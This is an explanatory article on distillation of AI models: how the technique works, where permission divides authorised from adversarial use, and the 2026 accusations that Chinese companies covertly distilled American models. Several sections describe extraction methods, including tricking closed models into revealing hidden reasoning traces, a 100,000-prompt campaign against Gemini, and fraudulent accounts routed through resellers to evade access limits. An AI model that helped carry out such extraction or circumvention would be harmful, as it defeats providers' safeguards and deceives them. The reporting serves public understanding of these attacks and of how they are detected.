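# Distillation attacks on AI models: whether training on a rival's outputs is theft, and which harms policy should target

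## What is distillation, and when is it called an attack?

Distillation means training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. AI companies use it routinely, often to make small, cheap models from large, expensive ones. Since February 2026, American AI companies and security agencies have accused Chinese companies of covertly distilling American models on a vast scale, and many people call this theft. Whether it is theft, and whether rules should target distillation itself or particular harms around it, depends a good deal on what the student gets from the teacher.

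The models in dispute are language models, which generate text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. It calculates the probabilities using billions of fixed numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. Customers of a closed model send requests through an API, the interface by which software reaches the model, and get back text but not the probabilities or the weights.

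### The original method

*KDFP* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, traces the technique to 2006, when Bucilă and colleagues trained small classifiers on data that larger models had generated. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and classic form. They wanted an alternative to the most accurate systems, which were very large networks, or averages of many networks, and were too slow to offer to large numbers of users.

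They noticed that the probabilities a network gives to wrong answers carry information. Given a photograph of a BMW, a network gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". The label "BMW" alone doesn't contain this information, so they trained the small network to reproduce all the probabilities the large network produced.

A network first computes a raw score zᵢ for each option i, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

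pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher T flattens the probabilities and brings the unlikely options into view. Take a teacher that must continue "She poured the coffee into a …" and has only three words to choose from, with invented scores of 5, 3 and −1:

| Next word | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 5 | 87.9% | 70.5% |
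| mug | 3 | 11.9% | 25.9% |
| shoe | −1 | 0.2% | 3.5% |

The student produces its own probabilities qᵢ at the same temperature, and training reduces the cross-entropy between the two sets:

loss = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

An untrained student that gives each word a probability of one third has a loss of 1.10 at T = 2. The lowest possible loss is 0.71, which the student reaches only by matching the teacher exactly. Each training step changes the student's scores in proportion to (pᵢ − qᵢ)/T, so here it raises "cup" and lowers the other two, "mug" only a quarter as much as "shoe". If the student had seen only the correct answer, "cup", training would have lowered "mug" and "shoe" equally, and the student would have had to learn from other examples that a mug is nearly right.

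When the true answers are available, Hinton and colleagues add a second, smaller term to the loss that rewards the student for getting them right. They also multiply the first term by T², because its effect on the scores would otherwise shrink as the temperature rises. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, the big network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training, but 74 when trained to match the big one's probabilities at T = 20. In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single parameter that made the student answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" when shown other digits.

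### Training on the teacher's text

Almost nobody outside the teacher's own company can do this with a closed frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, because the method needs the teacher's probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most frontier models do not expose the scores behind those probabilities. People now usually use "distillation" in a simpler sense, which Nathan Lambert's textbook on the later stages of training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as using a stronger model's outputs to train a smaller one. The developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, keeps the good answers, and trains the student to produce them.

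The mathematics is a cut-down version of the original. Ideally the student would match the teacher's probabilities over all possible answers, but there are far too many answers to add up. Lambert credits the shortcut to Kim and Rush, who in 2016 took a single likely answer from the teacher and treated it as the only one the teacher could have given. The loss then becomes

loss = −Σⱼ log q(wordⱼ | prompt and earlier words)

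and training makes each word of the teacher's answer more probable, given the words before it. If the student gives the three words of a short answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the loss is 2.41. Two thirds of that comes from the third word, where training pushes hardest. This is ordinary fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on examples, and the only unusual thing about it is who wrote the examples.

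Sampled text leaves out much of the information in the teacher's probabilities. In the coffee sentence, the student sees only "cup" and doesn't learn how likely "mug" was. Sending the same prompt a thousand times to an API that samples at T = 1 would return "mug" about 119 times and "shoe" about twice. That would recover the teacher's probabilities fairly well, but only for one word of one sentence, and at a thousand times the price.

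Recent models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and a student model that trains on a teacher's traces can pick up the steps as well as the result. Examples with traces are much longer. By the figures in Lambert's *Lecture 7*, Stanford's Alpaca data set of 2023 had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or about 200 tokens per example. OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning data set from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 per example. Providers of closed models have mostly stopped showing full traces, so developers who want them now turn to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, or try to trick closed models into revealing them. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, assumes that Chinese companies do get hidden traces by tricking closed models. The legal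 commentator Bahrad Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, sees no evidence that anyone has obtained full traces.

The teacher can also score the student's answers. In reinforcement learning, the student produces several answers to a question, each answer is scored, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. When another company's model does the scoring, the student learns that model's judgement of what a good answer looks like, without having to copy any of its sentences. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a set-up in which the teacher provides only text, and the developer uses that text to work out feedback on the student's own attempts.

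Marking fixes a weakness of plain imitation. A student trained only on the teacher's answers has had no training on what comes after its own mistakes, so one odd word can lead to another. In an older analysis of imitation learning that Lambert cites, the expected damage can grow with the square of the answer's length, but only in proportion to the length if the teacher corrects the student's own attempts. Lambert treats this as an analogy for language models, not a guarantee. AI marking also costs less than human marking. Lambert estimates that a mid-priced model costs under a cent per prompt, against $1 to $10 or more for a human judgement, but doubts that anyone can afford to use the most expensive models as markers through a long training run.

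A developer that owns both models can combine marking with the original method. The student writes, and each token's mark is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token minus the logarithm of the student's. For the untrained student above, the mark is about −5.0 if it writes "shoe" and about +1.0 if it writes "cup". This method usually requires both models to cut text into the same tokens, which is one reason it is common within a single company's family of models.

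| Form | What the student trains on | What it can pick up | Access the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | The teacher's probabilities for each next token | The answer and how good the alternatives were | The teacher's weights, or an interface that reveals the probabilities |
| Imitating text | Written answers, sometimes with reasoning traces | Content, style and, with traces, the working | Ordinary API access; for traces, an open-weight teacher or a way round the provider's restrictions |
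| Learning from marks | The student's own answers, with the teacher's feedback | The teacher's standards of judgement | Ordinary API access, often over a long period |

### What distillation does not copy

Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself and can run it at full strength without any training. A distiller, as Sokhansanj points out, downloads neither weights nor source code, and the teacher remains a black box. The distiller needs another model and the computing power to train it, and the trained model has different weights from the teacher's, often in a network of a different size and design.

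Distillation is also different from working out the teacher's weights by querying it. If a secret model were just y = ax + b, querying it at two different values of x would reveal a and b exactly. An attacker could try something similar on part of a neural network and, if it worked, would have the real parameters for that part. A distiller doesn't need them, because many different sets of weights give much the same answers and any of those sets will do.

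This difference does not settle whether the distiller has taken something. Hinton and colleagues argued that a model's knowledge is better understood as its mapping from inputs to outputs than as its parameters. On that view, a distiller acquires part of the model's knowledge without taking its weights.

A model can also be trained on another model's outputs by accident. People post a lot of AI-generated text online, and a company that collects web pages for training takes some of it in without opening an account, writing a prompt or choosing a teacher model. The company's model may still pick up a few of another model's habits, so a resemblance between two models is weak evidence that one company deliberately distilled the other's.

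It is not always clear whether one model has been distilled from another. In *The distillation panic*, an essay for the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert describes a team that uses a GPT model's answers to train a small tool for turning PDF files into clean text. The team runs the tool over a large number of documents and trains a new model from scratch on the result. Lambert asks whether that final model is "distilled from GPT" and leaves the question open. Anyone writing a rule that forbade distillation as such would have to answer it.

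### Who distils, and from whom

Distillation is least controversial when a company uses it on its own models. In the February 2026 post that accused three Chinese companies, Anthropic also called distillation widely used and legitimate, citing AI companies that make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A distilled model can sometimes outperform the model it learned from. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and credits much of that lead to good internal distillation from Opus.

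Companies also use the method to merge models. They train separate specialists in, say, mathematics and programming, and then use each one to score a single student model's answers in its field. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) lists several recent frontier models made this way, including models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The word "distillation" in a Chinese company's technical report may therefore refer only to the company's own models.

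Other developers invite outsiders to distil. Meta publishes a guide, *Distillation*, on using its Llama models as teachers, and offers a free tool for generating the training data. Much of the training data for Nvidia's Nemotron models came from Chinese open-weight models, according to Interconnects. The Olmo models, which Lambert helped to build at the research institute Ai2, were trained with both open and closed teachers. Using closed teachers puts such projects in a grey area, because providers' terms generally forbid using outputs to build competing models but are seldom enforced. Developers distil mostly to save money. A developer at the American company Zyphra explains in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that Zyphra distils too, because models supply much the same quality as human experts for far less money and trouble.

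The best-known admission came from Elon Musk, who testified on 30 April 2026 in Oakland, California, in a lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether Musk's own company, xAI, had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk replied that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies" and, when asked whether that meant yes, answered "partly". Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called the admission perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial so far. According to a Reuters report that TechRound relayed, Musk added that it is standard practice to use other AIs to "validate" one's own, which may mean only testing.

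Musk's admission that xAI had done it is credible because he had little to gain by making it, although "partly" leaves unclear how much xAI distilled or by what route. His claim about everyone else is weaker evidence, because he had an obvious reason to make the conduct sound normal. Lambert similarly thinks that most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources have very likely distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini to some degree, but this is an insider's estimate rather than a count.

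### Permission is the dividing line

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation in its *Issue Brief*, published on 23 February 2026. It defines authorised distillation as distillation within a company or under an open model's permissive licence. Adversarial distillation, it says, "often involves covert or indirect access" and often breaks the developer's terms of use or licence.

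Under that definition, the same training process can be authorised or adversarial. Suppose an engineer writes a script that sends 100,000 mathematics problems to a teacher model, collects the worked answers and fine-tunes a smaller student model on them. This is authorised if the engineer works for the teacher's developer, or if the teacher is an open model with a permissive licence. It is adversarial if the engineer works for a rival and uses a disguised account. The prompts, answers, loss function and finished student could be identical in all three cases.

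The Frontier Model Forum comes close to conceding this. It lists the main adversarial methods, including drawing out reasoning traces, asking a model to criticise candidate traces, getting it to explain how it grades, and generating synthetic data, but adds that people also use all of them for benign purposes, which makes detection hard. Outsiders usually have only a model's text, while a company can use its own model's probabilities, but plenty of authorised distillation also uses only text. The American security agencies that accused Chinese companies in September 2026 made the same distinction. Their advisory, as reported in *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026), called distillation "legitimate and useful" in the same sentence that condemned the Chinese campaigns.

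The Forum's two categories don't clearly cover a start-up that pays for an account in its own name, hides nothing, and trains a competing product on the answers. The start-up has broken the terms, but without any covert access. By using the word "often" in its definition, the Forum avoids saying whether that is adversarial.

In Interconnects, Lambert calls "distillation attack" "a horrible term" because it will cast suspicion of crime on a technique that universities and small companies depend on. Lambert, who builds distilled models and so has an interest in protecting the word "distillation", would call the conduct "jailbreaking or abuse". That wording has the advantage of identifying what honest distillers don't do, but it doesn't cover the start-up with the honest account, which has jailbroken nothing. "Unauthorised distillation" covers both that start-up and the hidden campaigns without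 presuming that either is an attack. The accusers reserve "distillation attack" for the campaigns, which they describe as covert and very large.

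## What are Chinese AI companies accused of, and how good is the evidence?

We know that Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones because some of their own researchers have published papers describing it. American companies and security agencies make the more serious accusation that Chinese companies do this covertly, through false accounts, and that one company's traffic reached almost three million requests a day. Almost all the evidence for this is in the American companies' private records. It is detailed and probably right in outline, but the American government has added claims with much weaker support.

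### The companies' accusations

The first company accused was DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up. Its R1 model drew wide attention in January 2025 because it reasoned nearly as well as the best American models and had reportedly cost little to train. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024.

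In a memo to the House select committee on China dated 12 February 2026, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had been developing ways to get around its access restrictions, using third-party services that hid where the requests came from (Seetharaman and Arámburo, Reuters). Most of the hostile activity OpenAI saw came from China, with occasional traces from Russia, according to Caixin Global (2026).

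On the same day, Google published its Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Its main example was a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems spotted the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It blamed researchers and private companies around the world, without naming any company or country. Mahmood's written testimony to the House committee nevertheless cited the report as evidence that Google had accused Chinese companies.

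Anthropic reported much larger numbers on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese start-ups, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of conducting over 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for 150,000, or less than 1%. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought it through proxy resellers, which hide who is using the model. Their requests concentrated on programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude mark answers for reinforcement learning and answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would get past Chinese censors.

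Anthropic then accused a far bigger company, Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. In a letter of 10 June to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, which The Standard reported, it said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges.

The largest figures so far come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September that covers seven Chinese companies:

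| Company | Anthropic's February post | Anthropic's June letter | Anthropic's September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | – | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | No figure |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | – | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | – | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
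| Xiaomi | – | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| SenseTime | – | – | No figure |

All the figures are minimums or close to it, and the two for Alibaba overlap in time, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The June letter's figure works out to about 640,000 exchanges a day. To reach 151 million by the end of July, Alibaba would have needed more than two million a day after the letter's period ended. Either daily traffic more than tripled after 5 June, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. Such an increase is quite possible, since Anthropic put the peak at nearly three million a day.

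These totals measure how much the companies used Claude, not how much training data they got. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days, and saved "at least a portion" for training. Relaying the rest deceived Moonshot's customers and exposed their data to a foreign company, but didn't train anything. Alibaba also used Claude as an ordinary engineering assistant to help build its internal systems, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected.

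Anthropic says SenseTime got part of its data by buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Because the buyer needs no access to Claude, a count of fraudulent accounts would miss this kind of distillation.

### The joint advisory

The American government's fullest statement is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory of 8 September. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named six companies and, for each, the American models it had allegedly distilled:

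| Company and its models | Alleged period | American models listed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (R1, V3) | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews; GPT-4, GPT-4o, "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" and GPT-5; Grok 4 |
| Moonshot (Kimi K2, K3) | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Fable 5; seven OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-5 Pro; Gemini 2.5 models; Grok Code Fast-1 |
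| Alibaba (Qwen) | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Opus and Sonnet; GPT-5 |
| MiniMax (M2) | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4 and Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro |
| StepFun (Step 4) | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5; GPT-5 Mini and Pro, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.2 |
| Z.AI (GLM) | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

The agencies put the total at billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. They also wrote that distillation is "the core" of the companies' strategy, and that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

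They based the "core" claim on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is a weak inference, because a company can run a huge distillation campaign and still make most of its progress by other means. Judging how much distillation contributed requires knowing what else went into the models, which the number of requests to Claude or GPT doesn't show.

The dates for DeepSeek cannot be right. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, when only three of the twelve American models in its row at most were out: GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the one the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini". Later versions explain some of the mismatch, because DeepSeek kept using both names. It updated R1 in mid-2025, and FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) mentions developers who thought the update had learned from Gemini. DeepSeek also released several new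 versions of V3, and the last, V3.2 in December 2025, could have drawn on every model in the list.

Later versions of R1 could explain the list of models but not the alleged period. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so nobody can have distilled either by the middle of that year. The agencies also describe R1 as a model released in early 2025, which suggests that they meant the original.

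The entry for MiniMax has a similar fault. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so only a later version of M2 could have been trained on its outputs. The agencies do not appear to have corrected either entry. Perhaps they had good evidence of which American models each company used, but poorer evidence of when and for what.

Other entries also look careless. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence, so anyone may distil it. It also includes one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana.

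The most consequential claim about Moonshot is that it used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best generally available model, to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, had already said much the same in July, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). Moonshot would have had little time to do this. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. In between, Anthropic shut off access for everyone after the Commerce Department put the model under export controls, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* dates the shutdown to 12 June and the return to 1 July, so Fable 5 was available for about eighteen days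 before K3's release.

That is a short time, but not impossibly short. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's earlier campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, and a developer can add fine-tuning data late. A bigger problem is that Anthropic, which ran the model, doesn't support the claim in its September report. Anthropic says that Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of models, and that only one distillation case involved a model of Fable's class. The only company it describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which tried and gave up. Moonshot could have obtained Fable's answers in a way that Anthropic missed or chose not to describe, but the public evidence for this claim is poor. Researchers made the same complaint the day after Kratsios spoke, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by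 Moonshot's Kimi K3*.

OpenAI has since made its own accusation, alleging on 30 September that Moonshot had distilled its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

### How the accusers identified the companies

To work out who is behind false accounts, a provider looks for what the accounts have in common. In February Anthropic said that it had matched network addresses, technical details of the requests and signs of shared infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same people on their own platforms. It said that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and that it had traced some of the accounts to particular researchers at the company. It also matched details in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of its senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic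 with the company's published product plans.

The content of the requests helps show what the accounts were for. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning. It looks harmless on its own, but is suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. A customer with a large analysis job might send many similar prompts, but would not disguise itself as hundreds of different users.

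This is how investigators usually attribute cyberattacks, and it can work well. Resellers make it harder because they mix traffic from many customers. Anthropic found that some accounts it had linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attributions, but it doesn't publish an error rate, so an outsider can't tell how many of the 151 million exchanges it might have assigned to the wrong company.

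Anthropic's guesses about motives deserve less weight. It says that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company. Because the reseller offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax, Anthropic infers that its purpose was to harvest conversations. Anthropic also suggests that Xiaomi may have offered a free trial of one of its models for a similar reason. Both guesses are plausible, but Xiaomi could equally have offered the trial just to let people try the model.

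### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can inspect very little of this evidence. Anthropic's September report gives other investigators domain names and a network address to look up for an unrelated dating-app fraud, but nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns. No lawsuit has forced anyone to produce records, either. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that the American companies had chosen to lobby rather than sue because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

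Testing the finished models doesn't settle the matter either. People sometimes ask a model what it is and treat a wrong answer as evidence that it was trained on another model's outputs. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, the model identified itself as Alibaba's Qwen to some users who asked in Chinese. Gjorgjievski (2026), in *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?*, thinks the likely cause was a mix of stray training data, sensitivity to the prompt's wording and possibly requests passing through resellers. A Chinese model that calls itself Claude is equally weak evidence of distillation.

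Published documents are a better source. In November Reuters reported on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, in an article carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Qwen. In April 2025 Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents.

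The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reviewed dozens of Chinese papers and argues that models built partly by distilling Western ones are used by the military and police.

The papers make it hard to deny that Chinese companies distil American models, and one of them comes from a company on the agencies' list. But the papers openly name the American models used. They describe how researchers made the data but not how they got access to the models, so they neither confirm nor contradict the claims about false accounts. The government documents that Reuters found encourage distillation in general but don't instruct companies to distil American models. This is consistent with the agencies' claim that Beijing was likely aware, but it doesn't show that Beijing knew of any covert campaign.

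Some evidence for the campaigns comes from a person familiar with Z.AI's plans, rather than from the accusers or published research. The person said that safeguards against distillation had helped to delay the company's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Such a delay suggests that Z.AI depended on the outputs of American models. But the claim rests on a single anonymous source, and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

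Some informed people who have reason to be wary of the accusers also accept the basic charge. Helen Toner left OpenAI's board in 2023 after voting to remove its chief executive. In Senate testimony in April, she said there was "strong evidence" that Chinese companies were using distillation to extract capabilities from American models (Toner, 2026). Lambert dislikes the term "distillation attack" but wrote in Interconnects that some Chinese companies are "hacking or jailbreaking APIs".

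### What the accusers stand to gain

Anthropic has long supported restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, and it used the February post to argue for them. It said that people who didn't know about the attacks would wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the restrictions had failed. Anthropic also has investors to consider. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune after the Alibaba letter, connected the dispute with Anthropic's planned share listing and the question of how well a leading AI company can defend its position. The accusation could help or hurt Anthropic with investors, because it suggests that a rival's success depended on copying, but also that rivals can copy the product cheaply.

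Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) observed that Google's report was a self-assessment in which Google presented itself as both victim and hero. The government's September advisory was also conveniently timed. Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* linked it to approaching talks with China on AI security. The advisory may not be independent of the companies' claims either, because OpenAI and Anthropic had heavily championed the investigation, according to Caixin Global.

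These interests don't make the figures false. Anthropic would take a serious legal and commercial risk by inventing campaigns by named companies, and OpenAI, a competitor with its own records, describes similar behaviour. The interests are a better reason to doubt the framing, such as what counts as an attack and how much it mattered. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that, after the February post, commentators pointed out that Anthropic had faced accusations over its own data collection, including a case over scraping Reddit. Anthropic had also reached a $1.5 billion settlement in September 2025 with authors who sued over copyrighted books. This history is relevant to whether Anthropic is well placed to complain, but not to whether its figures are accurate.

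### The replies

DeepSeek addressed the early accusation about R1 in response to reviewers for Nature, which published the R1 paper in September 2025. It told them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. But it acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so that model might have learned from them indirectly.

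DeepSeek's denial contradicts the American agencies, who say that it distilled American models to make training data for R1. Nature's reviewers had the paper but not all of the training data, so publication doesn't show that the denial is true. The denial also covers only the original R1, so it doesn't address Anthropic's claims about what DeepSeek did in 2026.

Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's June letter, and did not respond to questions about the document review either.

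Beijing has been more vocal. After Kratsios accused Moonshot, China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes both claims in the introduction to its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. A flat denial is hard to reconcile with the papers that Chinese researchers have published. By July, in private talks with American officials, Chinese officials were defending distillation as a standard technique.

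The ministry also countered that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported on 27 July. Some have, including Nvidia, but Nvidia used open-weight models, whereas Anthropic had barred Chinese companies from using Claude at all.

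## How much do the accused companies' models owe to distillation?

Chinese companies' models would probably be worse if they had never trained on American outputs, but nobody has measured how much worse. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI, gives the most careful public estimate. It tentatively concludes that distillation lets a company reach a given level of ability with several times less computing power. That saving is large, but probably too small to explain on its own how companies with a tenth of the American leaders' computing power have stayed within months of them.

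Most claims about harm depend on how much distillation contributed to the accused companies' models. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model that helps criminals break into computers. If the model would have been just as good at this without Claude's outputs, stopping the distillation would have protected nobody. If the company would have needed another six months to build an equally capable model without them, distillation is responsible for six months of extra danger. The same reasoning applies to claims that distillation undermines American investment or export controls. It doesn't apply to the deception, because opening thousands of false accounts is dishonest even if the company learns nothing from them.

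### The missing comparison

The direct test would be to train a Chinese model twice, once with American models' outputs and once without. *Adversarial Distillation*, a 2026 report by the Washington think tank CNAS, says outsiders can't do this because they lack the developer's starting model and training data, and the distilled data is scattered across several American companies' records. The training runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

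Distillation is only one way Chinese companies benefit from the United States, so its contribution needs to be separated from the others. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) also list smuggled chips, espionage, purchased training environments and the everyday help engineers get from American models. A company that uses Claude to debug its training software benefits from Claude without distilling it.

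Comparing finished models is a poor substitute for the experiment. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce that pattern if programming skills are easier to extract than puzzle-solving, but the pattern could also arise if companies chose to spend limited resources on the skills that customers pay for.

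Moonshot's Kimi K3 has an even more uneven record. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, against 89.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the much harder Terminal-Bench 4, K3 scored 21.5% and Astra 57.9%. These results don't establish that K3 copied the familiar skills and lacks the deeper ones, since Grok 4.6, from Musk's xAI, scored almost the same on the two tests, 88.4% and 20.3%. Grok isn't a clean comparison, because Musk has admitted that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, but nobody would infer from Grok's scores alone that it was a copy.

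The history of the gap is ambiguous too. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American technology-policy institute SCSP, estimates from Epoch AI's chart that the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

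Chinese companies had therefore closed most of the gap before 2026, when the largest campaigns that Anthropic has reported took place. This counts against the idea that those campaigns let China catch up. Earlier distillation, which Microsoft's researchers suspected as early as 2024, could still have contributed. SCSP itself warns that benchmark scores can't be used to separate Chinese companies' own progress from gains due to distillation.

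### How much data did they collect?

Anthropic counts exchanges, but the amount of training data also depends on their length. The table assumes 5,000 tokens per exchange, for illustration. It compares the results with two figures DeepSeek has published: the 14.8 trillion tokens in the main training run of its V3 model, and the roughly 800,000 examples it used to fine-tune its R1 model.

| Campaign, by Anthropic's count | Exchanges | Tokens at 5,000 each | Share of V3's training tokens | Compared with R1's fine-tuning examples |
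|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot (February post) | 16 million | 80 billion | 0.5% | 20 times as many |
| DeepSeek alone (February post) | 150,000 | 0.75 billion | 0.005% | About a fifth |
| DeepSeek (14 days in July) | 12.1 million | 60 billion | 0.4% | 15 times as many |
| Alibaba (May to July) | 151 million | 755 billion | 5% | 189 times as many |

Most of these campaigns look tiny compared with V3's training data but huge compared with R1's fine-tuning data. The second comparison is more useful because companies mostly use other models' answers in the later stages of training. But it overstates how much the campaigns contributed, since the totals include relayed customer requests and everyday engineering help, and not every exchange produced a usable example.

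The token figures are even rougher. In Interconnects, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. He judged that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training. For comparison, the fine-tuning set for his team's Olmo 3 had about 20 billion tokens. But a programming agent typically resends its whole history with each request, so a long exchange may contain little new text.

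CNAS uses Lambert's range to argue that, even divided among the three companies, the data would exceed R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". It puts that set at 6.4 billion tokens, so an equal split would give each company 8 to 21 times as much, or roughly one order of magnitude. The real split was very unequal. On Lambert's assumptions, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning set.

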